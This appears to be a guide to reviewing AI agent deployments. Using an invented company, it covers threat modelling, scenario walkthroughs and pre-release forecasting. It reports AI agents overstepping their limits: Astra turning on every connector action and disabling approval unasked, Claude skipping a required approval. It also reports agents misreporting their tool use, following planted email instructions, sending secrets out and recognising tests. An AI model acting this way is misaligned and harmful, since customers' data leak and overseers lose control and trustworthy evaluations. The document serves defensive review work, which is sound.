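In one of Goel's scenarios, an agent in a closely restricted environment can start an automated job that releases software. The job has wider rights than the agent, so the agent gains those rights indirectly. The forwarding rule in the invented company works similarly. The assistant needs only a moment to create it, and the mail system then forwards messages for as long as the rule exists.

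Goel also ran a small experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, giving it five tools and four tasks. Each task ran ten times without a defence and ten times with one.

| What the agent did wrong | Unsafe runs, no defence | Defence | Unsafe runs, with defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used a command line where file tools were enough | 4 of 10 | offer only the necessary tools | 0 of 10 |
| Followed instructions planted in project files | 9 of 10 | filter the content | 5 of 10 |
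| Read secrets from its environment | 10 of 10 | remove the secrets | 0 of 10 |
| Ran a script that sent secrets out | 10 of 10 | check scripts against a policy | 0 of 10 |

No secrets leaked in the first task, where "unsafe" means only that the agent chose a more powerful tool than it needed, which is a warning sign but not yet harm. Filtering the content worked worst and added more than 3,200 seconds, because the agent kept retrying to get around what the filter had removed. Taking away tools and secrets worked better, but one more task in ten failed when the agent had a narrower choice of tools.

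The tasks were artificial, GPT-5.1 is no longer a current model, and Goel claims the rates only for this setup. The zeros are also somewhat uncertain, because an agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would still get through ten runs cleanly about a third of the time. Still, the experiment convincingly shows that an agent can leak secrets while every system functions correctly.

### One path in the invented company

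The reviewer can now trace a path from a customer's email to documents leaving the firm. A stranger writes to the shared mailbox about a late parcel, and the email also contains text meant for the assistant and hidden from the employee. The employee asks the assistant to draft a reply. The assistant reads the email, treats the hidden text as part of its task, searches the document drive and opens the salary tables. It can then get the contents out by sending an email, creating a forwarding rule, sharing the file by link or writing them into the reply.

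Reviewers often draw this as an attack tree, in which some steps must all succeed and others are alternatives. In symbols, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or":

*leak* = *read email* ∧ *follow hidden text* ∧ *open file* ∧ (*send* ∨ *forward* ∨ *share* ∨ *reply*)

Blocking any one of the steps joined by "and" breaks the path. The alternatives in brackets are blocked only if the company blocks all four.

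The company can't block the first step, because the assistant's job is to read strangers' emails. Whether the assistant follows the hidden text depends on the model and on filters, and the company can't rely on either. The *open file* step is more promising, because the assistant needs only the returns policy and some standard letters to draft replies. An administrator could limit the document connector to a folder containing only those, which would keep the salary tables out of reach even if the model followed the hidden text.

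Of the four ways data can leave, the administrator can switch off three without affecting the task: sending new emails, forwarding rules and sharing. The agent still needs to reply, and replies are the hardest to secure because in customer service they go to whoever wrote the email, in this case the attacker. Meta's option of sending only to trusted recipients doesn't help here.

The company in the example decides to limit the folder and switch off the three tools. This closes the path to the documents, but a similar path runs through the customer database, which the assistant needs. The program could allow lookups only for the customer whose address the email came from, so most attackers would get only their own data. An attacker who forged a customer's address could still get that customer's data into a draft, but the reply would normally go to the real customer unless the attacker also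 redirected it. An administrator should also limit the mail connector to the shared mailbox.

If the database connector can't restrict lookups in this way, the reviewer records the remaining risk: "A hostile email may cause the assistant to put one customer's data into a reply to somebody else. Only the employee who reads the draft can prevent this." The entry should also name who accepts the risk. Scenario walkthroughs and hazard methods such as STPA are better for finding how the same bad draft could arise without an attacker.

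### How much reviewers miss

The best-known study of STRIDE suggests that finished threat models are usually incomplete. In 2015, Scandariato and colleagues reported on 57 final-year master's students in computer science who had analysed a digital publishing system over three successive years of a course. The students worked in teams, using about 50 pages of documentation and Microsoft's catalogue of threats. In the first two years, the ten teams spent an average of 25 hours each. They found 21 correct threats, reported five incorrect ones and overlooked 39.

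Excluding the time spent writing up the threats, this came to 1.8 correct threats an hour. In the third year, the system was larger and already had some security controls, and the rate fell to 0.5. Across the study, 19% to 24% of the reported threats were wrong, and the teams missed 64% to 69% of the threats they should have found. If the reviewers in the invented company missed the same share, a list of 20 correct threats would leave out about 40 others.

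Teams varied widely around these averages. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Spending more time didn't reliably produce more correct threats. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and most seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

These were all students working on the same system. The researchers also counted a threat as missed if it was in the catalogue and applied to the system but the team's report gave no example of it, so some of the missed threats may have been minor. For agents, the catalogue could instead lead to an undercount of missed threats, because a threat it doesn't contain can't be counted as missed. The third-year teams did write more thorough security requirements after using STRIDE. They had previously assumed that users would log in somehow, and now specified how.

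*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) describes the values in the 2015 study as similar to those for another version of the method. That makes a fluke less likely, although Scandariato was also a co-author of the experiment being repeated. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) studied industrial experts, whose results should be a better guide to company reviews, and compared a technique that considers risk from the start with one that leaves it until the end. The two techniques were equally productive, but experts using the risk-first one found twice as many high-priority threats, while the others found more medium and low-priority ones and finished early. For an agent, this favours starting from the worst outcome, such as customer data leaving the firm, and working backwards through the tools.

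Identifying a threat helps little if the control against it fails. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, describe two authorised attacks their IBM Research team carried out in 2025 on proprietary agent products. One product was an assistant that proposes fixes for reported software faults. Its developers thought that a user who tagged a report for the assistant consented to everything it then did. But an outsider could add text to the report that the assistant read and the user couldn't see.

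A filter for dangerous commands also failed, because the testers could use some permitted commands to run others. Once inside, they could reach data from other projects. The monitoring system raised no alarm, because the activity came from a trusted internal service. The other product, a platform for building agents, also isolated its programs poorly and kept data that later users might have been able to read.

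Tests of two products can't show how common such weaknesses are. The tests are useful because each control had seemed reasonable to developers who worked under formal security reviews. A reviewer can guard against the same mistake by writing down what each control depends on and having somebody test it. In the invented company, the remaining control is an employee who reads the draft, and it depends on that employee noticing data that don't belong there. To test it, a colleague could email the shared mailbox a harmless hidden request to mention a made-up customer, then see whether the name gets into the draft and whether the employee stops it.

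## Walking through realistic scenarios of use

Most of the 900 emails the invented company receives each day contain no attack. They are from customers asking where a parcel is, but the reviewer still has to work out what the assistant and the staff will do with them. A scenario walkthrough starts with an employee trying to get through the day's work, rather than with what an attacker might want, as threat modelling did.

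### Building scenarios from real work

The reviewer first needs to know how staff answer email now. The easiest way to find out is to interview them about particular occasions. An employee who is asked how complaints are handled will probably describe the official procedure. Asking "Tell me about the last complaint you answered" is more likely to bring up details such as a phone call to the warehouse or a private file of standard replies.

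Watching people work reveals habits they no longer notice. In the invented company, the reviewer sits beside four employees for two hours each. Three of them keep the delivery firm's website open all morning because about a third of customers ask about a parcel. Nobody mentioned this in the interviews. If the assistant can't check parcels, staff will probably look for a tool that can, so the reviewer has found a likely cause of out-of-scope use before the launch. People tend to follow the rules more closely when they are being watched, so the reviewer should also ask about shortcuts and promise that the answers won't affect anyone's appraisal.

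The reviewer then picks a few situations, including some in which staff are short of time or information. In the invented company they are:

- **An ordinary day.** A customer asks where a parcel is, and the assistant looks up the order and drafts a reply.
- **A busy day.** Sixty emails are waiting late on a Friday, with two people on shift.
- **A handover.** An employee falls ill halfway through a complaint. A colleague carries on from the assistant's draft without knowing what the employee promised the customer by phone.
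- **An exception.** A woman asks the company to close her late husband's account, so the person writing is not the customer in the database.
- **A shortcut.** An employee tells the assistant to answer "all the parcel emails" at once.

Each scenario needs about half a page covering the time, the people, the tools and the settings. It also needs numbers, because with only "a busy day" to go on, everyone in the room can assume there was still time to read the drafts.

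### Four questions at each step

At every step, the team asks what the agent sees, what it may do, what the person does, and what anyone would notice. The team should use the inventory, not the approval record, to establish what the agent may do. For the person, it should describe what a real employee would do in the time available.

A scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies shows why all four are useful. An organisation gives its software-patching agent broad rights to change files. An insider asks the agent to apply a security patch everywhere and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent treats this as one routine request. Because nobody limited its rights to patching, it may delete the logs even though the insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group. Someone might later notice that the logs are missing, but by then the organisation has lost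 evidence it may need.

The bereaved customer's email to the invented company causes trouble without any malice from the staff or the assistant. The email comes from an unfamiliar address, and the assistant finds the husband's account by name. It may read his payments, and it drafts a kind letter that mentions a balance of £340. The employee sees a considerate, accurate reply and sends it. If the writer was an estranged relative, the company has disclosed a customer's finances to the wrong person, and nobody in the office has reason to suspect it. Checking the draft for errors would not have helped, because the mistake was to reply with account details before confirming who was asking.

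### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would deal with a situation talk it through in a meeting, without touching the real system. A facilitator reads out the start of the scenario, asks each person what they would do, and then adds a new fact. Someone else writes down every question nobody can answer.

The invented company's exercise might start with a phone call on Monday morning. A customer says a reply on Friday contained a stranger's address. The head of customer service wants to know how many other customers are affected. The administrator can list the replies that went out but can't tell which ones an employee had read. The facilitator adds that the stranger has complained too, and the group finds that nobody knows who is allowed to switch the assistant off. With six people for two hours and a day of preparation, the exercise would take about 20 hours of work.

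Tabletop exercises are good at exposing gaps between departments. The agencies describe a problem in which several agents approve payments or update records together, and fragmented logs make it hard to establish which agent caused an error. An exercise can help with this by revealing beforehand that each log has a different owner. But participants reason from what they believe about the product. If they all think it requires confirmation before sending anything, the exercise will proceed on that assumption even if it is wrong.

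### Pre-mortems

In a pre-mortem, the team assumes that the project has already failed and explains why. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, from EFCOG, a group of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, gives a detailed procedure. A senior member of the project explains the plan, and the facilitator then declares it a disaster. Everyone spends up to 20 minutes silently writing down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time, so that nobody uses up everyone else's points. The group waits until this is done before discussing what to do about each risk, and members can vote for the three that worry them most.

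In the invented company, the facilitator might say: "It is six months after the launch. We have switched off the assistant and are writing to 200 customers to apologise. What happened?"

Participants write in silence because people often keep doubts to themselves. McDermott (2023) describes a class on pre-mortems given by Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularised them. When Klein showed the agenda and asked for comments, nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events but had explained them away.

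EFCOG examined 39 pre-mortems at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. They took about three hours each and identified 32 risks on average, ranging from 11 to 60. With eight people in the room, that would be 45 minutes of staff time per risk. EFCOG concludes that the technique is far more efficient than the alternatives, but gives no comparable figures for them. Of 425 risks recorded in project registers, 74% came from pre-mortems and 26% from later reviews that went through the project part by part. The pre-mortems had the advantage of coming first, when the obvious risks had not yet been listed. The 26% is more useful to a reviewer, because it shows that the pre-mortems missed about a quarter of the risks the projects eventually recorded.

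People who recommend pre-mortems often cite a 30% improvement, and many overstate what it measures. In a 2007 article, Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". EFCOG repeats this claim as an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks. Klein's source was an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, *Back to the Future* (1989), in which people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the experimenters counted the reasons but did not assess their quality. The extra reasons may not have been useful.

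Collins also describes a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff that provides better evidence. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave them 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Experts who judged the results blind found that the teams using pre-mortems identified more risks that were both creative and plausible than the teams that brainstormed. The pre-mortem teams were also better at identifying hard-to-predict risks that people had missed in the real case behind the scenario. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because the experiment had at most 25 teams and only one task.

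Two other findings affect how a company should run the session. Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a plan for a flu lockdown, and a pre-mortem reduced their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. That may help just before an approval meeting, though lower confidence doesn't by itself make a plan better. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi (2021) found that people doing a pre-mortem tend to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck, more than their own skill or effort. In the invented company, the list could be full of vendor faults and hackers but leave out unread drafts. The facilitator can ask everyone to include at least one failure that their own team caused.

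People may also hold back if they expect their words to circulate. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) worried about leaks, so they ran their pre-mortems on government strategy quietly in a trusted group and kept no written record. A risk review needs a record, because somebody has to check later whether the company dealt with the risks, but it can leave out the name of the person who raised each one.

### Generating scenarios with STPA

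Interviews and pre-mortems depend on what people remember or imagine. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, is more systematic. It examines decisions and commands, and can find harm that occurs even when no component has broken. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend it for AI agents because these systems' security problems often come from interactions between their parts.

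The analyst first lists the hazards and draws a diagram of who controls what. In the invented company, one hazard could be that a customer's data reach somebody else (H1), and another that a customer receives a false statement or promise (H2). The head of customer service controls the staff through instructions and targets. The staff control the assistant through requests and approvals, and the assistant controls the mail system through tool calls.

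The next step is to look for unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) defines these as control actions that lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. Its running example is an aircraft's automatic brake, which has to work on landing but could cause a crash during take-off. A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The description of each unsafe control action has five parts: the way it is unsafe, who or what takes the action, the action itself, the context, and the hazard.

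| How it is unsafe | Who or what acts | Control action | Context (invented) | Hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not provided | the employee | reject a draft | when it contains another customer's address | H1 |
| Provided | the assistant | send a reply | when it promises a refund nobody has authorised | H2 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | the assistant | save a draft | before the database has returned the order | H2 |
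| Stopped too soon or applied too long | the employee | let the assistant send without asking | after the backlog that justified it has gone | H1, H2 |

The last kind applies only to actions that continue for some time. Sending an email takes a moment, but permission to send email can last for months, and a reviewer who considers only individual tool calls could easily miss it.

The analyst then asks how each unsafe action could happen. Often, whoever is in control misunderstands the situation. In the last row, for example, the employee may think the permission ends when the window closes, and the screen may not show otherwise. Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, recommends starting with a few broad scenarios, looking for a solution, and going into detail only if there isn't one. If the permission can expire every evening, the team needn't work out every way somebody might forget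 to withdraw it.

The *STPA Handbook* describes the four categories as provably complete, but the team can still fail to think of the context that matters. For example, nobody would have written the third row without knowing that the database is sometimes slow.

STPA considers the worst case, so the analyst has to list an unsafe action even when a safeguard exists. This helps when reviewing agents, because someone could otherwise dismiss half the table by saying that staff read every draft. However, the resulting list is long and doesn't show how likely each unsafe action is. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, reports that a more formal version of the scenario step often catches previously unknown flaws, but has more rules and takes longer to teach. For one assistant with three connectors, an afternoon with the ordinary table is probably enough.

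### Trying the live product

In a hands-on walkthrough, the reviewer does the task in the real product with a test account, instead of relying on the names of its settings. Michael and Roesner, two researchers at the University of Washington, did this with five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. They were comparing the ways in which users can set permissions in research proposals and in products. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, describe six steps, which a company could follow almost unchanged:

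1. Set up the agent in a clean environment, with a new account.
2. Look through the menus for permission settings.
3. Grant a few permissions, such as access to a test mailbox or a single folder.
4. Ask the agent to do tasks that those permissions should allow.
5. Repeat the tasks under every available setting, in a fresh session each time.
6. Withdraw the permission, then repeat the tasks and check the menus to see whether the access has really gone.

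| Agent | What Michael and Roesner found |
| --- | --- |
| Claude (chatbot) | It created an email draft without asking, although the setting was "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork (desktop agent) | Users could not withdraw file access from a session that already had it |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | It asked before every action covered by a permission, with no way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | It had no permission settings for its remote browser and used Gmail without asking |
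| Codex (desktop agent) | An AI model could review actions in place of the user, but this was off by default and applied to the whole session |

For the draft, Michael and Roesner had the browser's log as well as the behaviour on the screen. The log showed that Claude had labelled the tool call as not requiring approval. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. When they asked Claude why, it said it had inferred permission from their request. They concluded that under "Needs approval", a language model sometimes decides whether a tool call needs approval, and that users can't turn this off without blocking the tool.

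An administrator who chose this setting because its name implies that Claude will ask first would be wrong about how the product works. In this case, saving the draft did little harm, and the user had arguably agreed to it by asking for one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that designers or operators should decide when human approval is necessary, and not delegate this to the agent. The test doesn't show that Claude would have sent the email without asking, so a company that relies on the setting should test sending separately.

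Claude Cowork's file access is an example of a permission that lasts too long. New sessions started without the old permissions, but earlier sessions stayed in the app's history and still had their access when a user reopened them. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, users could permanently end this access only by uninstalling the app or, where possible, through the operating system. They would not have found this without the sixth step, because the problem appears only when somebody tries to take the access back.

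The study covers the products of two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, over a few weeks. The software is closed, so the researchers could observe what the agents did but had to infer why. The results may also be out of date. Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance in ChatGPT's chat mode, although OpenAI's guide includes the "Allow all actions" level. OpenAI may have added the option after their tests, or their account may not have had it. A reviewer should therefore copy the method but check the findings.

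In the invented company, testing nine action tools under three settings would take 27 runs, which one person could do in a day or two. It would be better to do the important runs several times, because the agencies warn that an agent may act differently even when the prompts look identical. They also warn that some agents change their behaviour during an evaluation, so ordinary-looking emails in the test mailbox are better than messages with "TEST" in the subject line.

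### How many people should take part

A single careful reviewer will miss a lot. The best-known evidence comes from research on usability, where evaluators go through a product looking for features that will confuse people. Hertzum and Jacobsen (2001), in *The Evaluator Effect*, reviewed 11 studies of three common methods, including a step-by-step walkthrough. For each pair of evaluators who had examined the same system with the same method, they took the problems both had found and divided them by the problems either had found:

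agreement = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Average agreement between evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%, depending on the study. Both experienced evaluators and novices disagreed, about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones. If two people produce lists of equal length, 5% agreement means each person found about 53% of the problems on the two lists combined. At 65% agreement, each found about 83%.

A simple model gives an idea of how many reviewers to involve. Suppose each reviewer independently has an even chance of noticing any given problem. Two reviewers would then have in common a third of the problems they found between them, which is near the middle of Hertzum and Jacobsen's range. One reviewer would find 50% of the problems, two would find 75%, three 88% and four 94%, so the fourth adds much less than the second.

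Reviewers with the same background tend to overlook the same things. Three security specialists might all fail to ask whether a widow is a customer. In the invented company, a sensible team would be an experienced customer-service employee, the administrator and someone who works on privacy. EFCOG also recommends a "wild card", a person with broad experience and no direct connection to the project. Each reviewer should go through the scenarios alone before the team compares notes, because early discussion tends to follow whoever speaks first.

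These usability studies were about confusing screens and are about 25 years old, so their percentages may not carry over to AI agents, but the general pattern probably does. The student teams in the STRIDE study also differed widely in what they found. Some of the disagreement in the usability studies came from vague criteria for what counts as a problem. A team can partly fix this by agreeing on the hazards first.

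### A backlog on a Friday afternoon

The busy-day scenario in the invented company begins at 4.15 pm, with 60 emails waiting and two employees who finish at five. Checking a draft against the order takes about three minutes, so checking all 60 would take about 180 minutes, but the two employees have only 90 minutes between them.

The administrator has stopped the assistant from starting new email conversations, but it can still send replies once an employee confirms. Each confirmation box has a "do not ask again" button.

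| Time | What the assistant sees and may do | What the employees do | What anyone would notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.15 | It reads each email they open, looks up the order and drafts a reply | They take emails from the shared mailbox one at a time and check the drafts properly | Nothing unusual |
| 4.30 | It asks for confirmation before each reply | They have sent ten replies, and one of them presses "do not ask again" | Nobody else sees the setting change |
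| 4.40 | It confuses two customers with the same surname and sends one the other's address | The employee who pressed the button opens one email after another and watches the queue shrink | The mail log shows a normal reply from that employee's account |
| 5.00 | It has no emails left | They go home on time | The team leader sees an empty queue and is pleased |
| Monday | It still sends that employee's replies without asking | The employee has forgotten about the button | A customer phones about a stranger's address |

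By five o'clock, the colleague who kept checking has read ten more drafts, bringing the total read to 20. The other 40 replies have gone out unread. If one draft in a hundred contains somebody else's address, the chance that at least one of those 40 did is about one in three. The following week could be nearly as bad, because an employee who handles seven or eight emails a day will send about 37 unread replies by Friday without making another decision.

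The company should remove the button if the product allows it, but the two employees would still be 90 minutes short. They might click through the remaining boxes without reading, which would leave the company with the same unread replies and a log full of confirmations. The head of customer service could also decide that routine parcel questions can wait until Monday, and approve a standard holding message that contains no customer data. Staff could then follow the rule about reading drafts and still go home on time.

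Before settling on this, the administrator should press the button in a test account to find out whether the permission covers only replies or other tools as well, whether it carries over to a new session, and whether an administrator can see and withdraw it. If only the employee can see it, the company can't rely on team leaders to notice it.

After the walkthrough, the team expects some employees to stop reading drafts when there are more emails than staff have time to check. The team can't determine from the walkthrough how many will do so or how often the assistant will confuse two customers. The one-in-a-hundred error rate and the three minutes per draft are guesses, and the team can replace them with measurements by running the assistant on past emails and watching a small group use it.

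## Forecasting behaviour with replays, simulated tools and pilots

The invented company still has only a guess at how often its assistant will put one customer's address in a reply to another.

Published test results are rarely enough to predict how an agent will behave in a particular deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, includes tests in office applications such as email and project management. OpenAI made these tests adversarial on purpose, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. With its default rules on when to ask for permission, the model caused an unwanted outcome in 3.0% of them. That rate is useful for comparing models, but it is a poor forecast for a customer-service mailbox, where it would mean 27 bad outcomes a day from 900 emails.

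To estimate how often something will happen, a reviewer has to watch the agent do ordinary work. There are three main ways to arrange this:

| Method | What is real | Main cost | Main distortion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replay recorded work with the new agent | The requests | Permission to use old records, and time to check the results | Nobody reacts to what the agent writes, and the connected systems have changed since |
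| Simulate the tools' answers | The requests and the agent's choices | Building the simulator and testing its realism | The agent may get answers that the real systems would not give |
| Run a limited pilot | Everything, for a few people | Customers suffer from the mistakes | Staff know that someone is watching, and have little time to form habits |

### Replaying old emails

In the invented company, the reviewer picks 2,000 emails at random from the past three months and has the assistant draft a reply to each. Random selection lets the reviewer estimate the error rate for all emails from that period, which a selection of interesting ones would not.

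The customer database has changed since the emails arrived. A customer who asked about a parcel in July has received it by now, so the assistant would find the order marked "delivered" and write a reply that made no sense. The administrator therefore restores a backup from the week of each email. A dummy version of the sending tool records every attempt to send and reports success, but doesn't send anything.

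Privacy staff may want to replace the customers' names first, but giving every customer a unique made-up surname could spoil the test by removing the shared surnames that confuse the assistant. In a related case, OpenAI suspected that its removal of identifying details had made GPT-5.5 seem to invent more facts than it did.

Checking the drafts takes the most time. At three minutes each, 2,000 drafts take 100 hours. A language model can do a first pass, but a person still has to check a sample of its verdicts, including drafts it didn't flag. If the reviewer finds nine drafts that contain another customer's data, the rate is 0.45%, or about four a day. Allowing for chance, the true figure is probably between two and eight a day.

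### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

OpenAI uses replays on a much larger scale to forecast how a new model will behave in ChatGPT. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
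2. Have the new model write the next response, under conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a way of measuring each kind of misbehaviour, and use its rate in the replay as the forecast.
5. After release, measure real conversations in the same way and compare.

If *X* is the new model and *Y* the old one, the forecast for a kind of misbehaviour *c* is

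*r*<sub>c</sub>(*X* → *Y*) ≈ *r*<sub>c</sub>(*X*),

where the left side is its rate when *X* continues conversations taken from *Y*, and the right side is its rate once people are using *X*.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment, and most of the other nine concerned deception, such as lying about what a tool had returned. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, did the grading.

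The GPT-5.4 forecasts were the strictest test. Williams and colleagues registered them publicly before the release, then revised them after it because they had made the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team had seen the results when they revised the forecasts, so the forecasts were blind, though not strictly made in advance. The team later corrected two errors in the comparison figures, and both corrections made the simulation look less impressive.

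The study tested whether the simulation could predict if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. It compared the simulation with "challenging prompts", a standard OpenAI test built from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Across three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 comparable cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%), and challenging prompts in seven (54%).

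The simulation's lead is real but somewhat overstated. Three of the six misses for challenging prompts were about extremism, where the test found no failures in either the old or the new model. The researchers counted these ties as wrong. Without them, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and challenging prompts seven. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, the simulation was right eight times and challenging prompts nine times. A reviewer should therefore not read much into a small predicted change.

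Forecasting the rates themselves was harder, as four of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show. The figures are per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

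In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate was 21 times too low, and assuming the old rate would have been more accurate.

Overall, the old rate was about as good a forecast as the simulation. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more useful when behaviour changed, coming closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. There is no earlier rate to use before a first launch. But if an organisation's agent is already running, last month's rate gives a quick forecast that a replay may not beat after a minor update.

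OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be either 15 or 6.67 in 100,000. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

To find the source of the errors, the team also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any difference in the rates had to come from the replay conditions. These conditions caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With perfectly realistic conditions, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the replays ran through different software from the live product, which they have since fixed.

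Any organisation with a running agent can run this check. The invented company can't do it before launch, because people wrote all its past replies, but it could later replay the emails from a pilot.

### What the study leaves out

The main study excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the API, through which other companies' software uses the models. It also excluded conversations with attached files and those of users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The results therefore mostly cover individuals chatting with ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues list new connectors among the changes that can make old conversations a poor guide to new ones.

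An organisation that connects an agent to its mail and databases can use the method, but it can't assume that its forecasts will usually be within a factor of 1.5 of the true value. It has to measure its own error, and it should repeat the replay when it adds a connector.

A company with no usable records could try public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat, a collection of anonymised chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to publication. They replayed 100,000 of the conversations with each of three models. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would behave better were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

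These results are surprisingly good for such old chats, but they are less encouraging for agents. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports errors about 37 times larger for the six categories closest to agents' work, including lying about tools. That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's average error of 3.6 times for all forms of misalignment, so the finding that errors are larger for these categories is more reliable than the figure itself. Larger errors are also to be expected, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% were only a greeting. A reviewer would probably learn more from a few hundred of the invented company's own emails.

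### Simulating the tools' answers

The invented company can restore a customer database from a backup, but it can't return the delivery firm's website to its state in July. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, so rebuilding everything is often impractical. Letting an untested agent use the live systems could cause the harm the reviewer wants to predict.

A language model can stand in for the tools, reading each call and writing a plausible answer. ToolEmu (2023) was an early step in this direction. Williams and colleagues developed the idea using roughly 120,000 recorded tasks in which OpenAI's own employees had used Codex. They gave the simulator four aids:

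- the original run, so that it could give the recorded answer to an identical call and reproduce failures such as a lost connection
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a searchable collection of calls and answers from other tasks
- read-only access to network services and connectors.

To test how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had no aids and in 49.5% when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the instructions for both the simulator and the judge, so a fresh judge might notice more. They also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, and it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real use.

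OpenAI has since made this part of its release process. For GPT-6 Astra, it replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It counted actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It found 34 for Astra (0.063%) and 73 for Sol (0.135%). The judge mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time.

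The comparison between the models is more trustworthy than either rate alone, because an unrealistic simulator is likely to distort both rates in similar ways. OpenAI still describes the results as evidence about internal use, not as a direct measure of safety for customers.

Simulated runs can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to look for. In one of the 34 cases, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to fix failing software tests. Astra turned on every available action across the helper's chat, code and task connections, switched off approval for individual actions, and scheduled the helper to run. A reviewer who assumed that only people change the approval setting would have missed this risk.

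If the invented company decided to add a parcel tool, the simulator could simulate the delivery firm's website. It should sometimes be slow or return an error. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, so a simulator that always answers promptly would make the assistant look better behaved than it is.

### When the model recognises the test

All these methods assume that the agent behaves in the test as it would in normal use. If it detects the test and acts more carefully, the forecast will understate the risk. The forecast can also overstate it, because an agent that treats the test as unreal may be careless about damage.

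Replays give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than invented tests do. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether recorded runs were tests or real use. It classed 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and between 98.9% and 100% of traditional tests. The traditional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

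Simulated tools may bring some of the problem back. In the Codex replay, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the agent misbehaves at a rate *r* when it suspects nothing, never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and suspects one in a share *w* of runs. The reviewer then observes

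*r*<sub>observed</sub> = (1 − *w*) × *r*.

With *w* at 9.6%, the true rate is only about 1.1 times the observed rate. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found signs of awareness in 50.6% of its runs at the highest reasoning setting. With *w* at 50.6%, the true rate would be about double the observed rate.

But the correction could be much too small if the model mainly suspects a test when it has an opportunity to misbehave, or suspects one without writing it down. When OpenAI left out the Codex tasks in which either model had shown awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so visible awareness doesn't explain its advantage. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence either way, partly because it had only three days.

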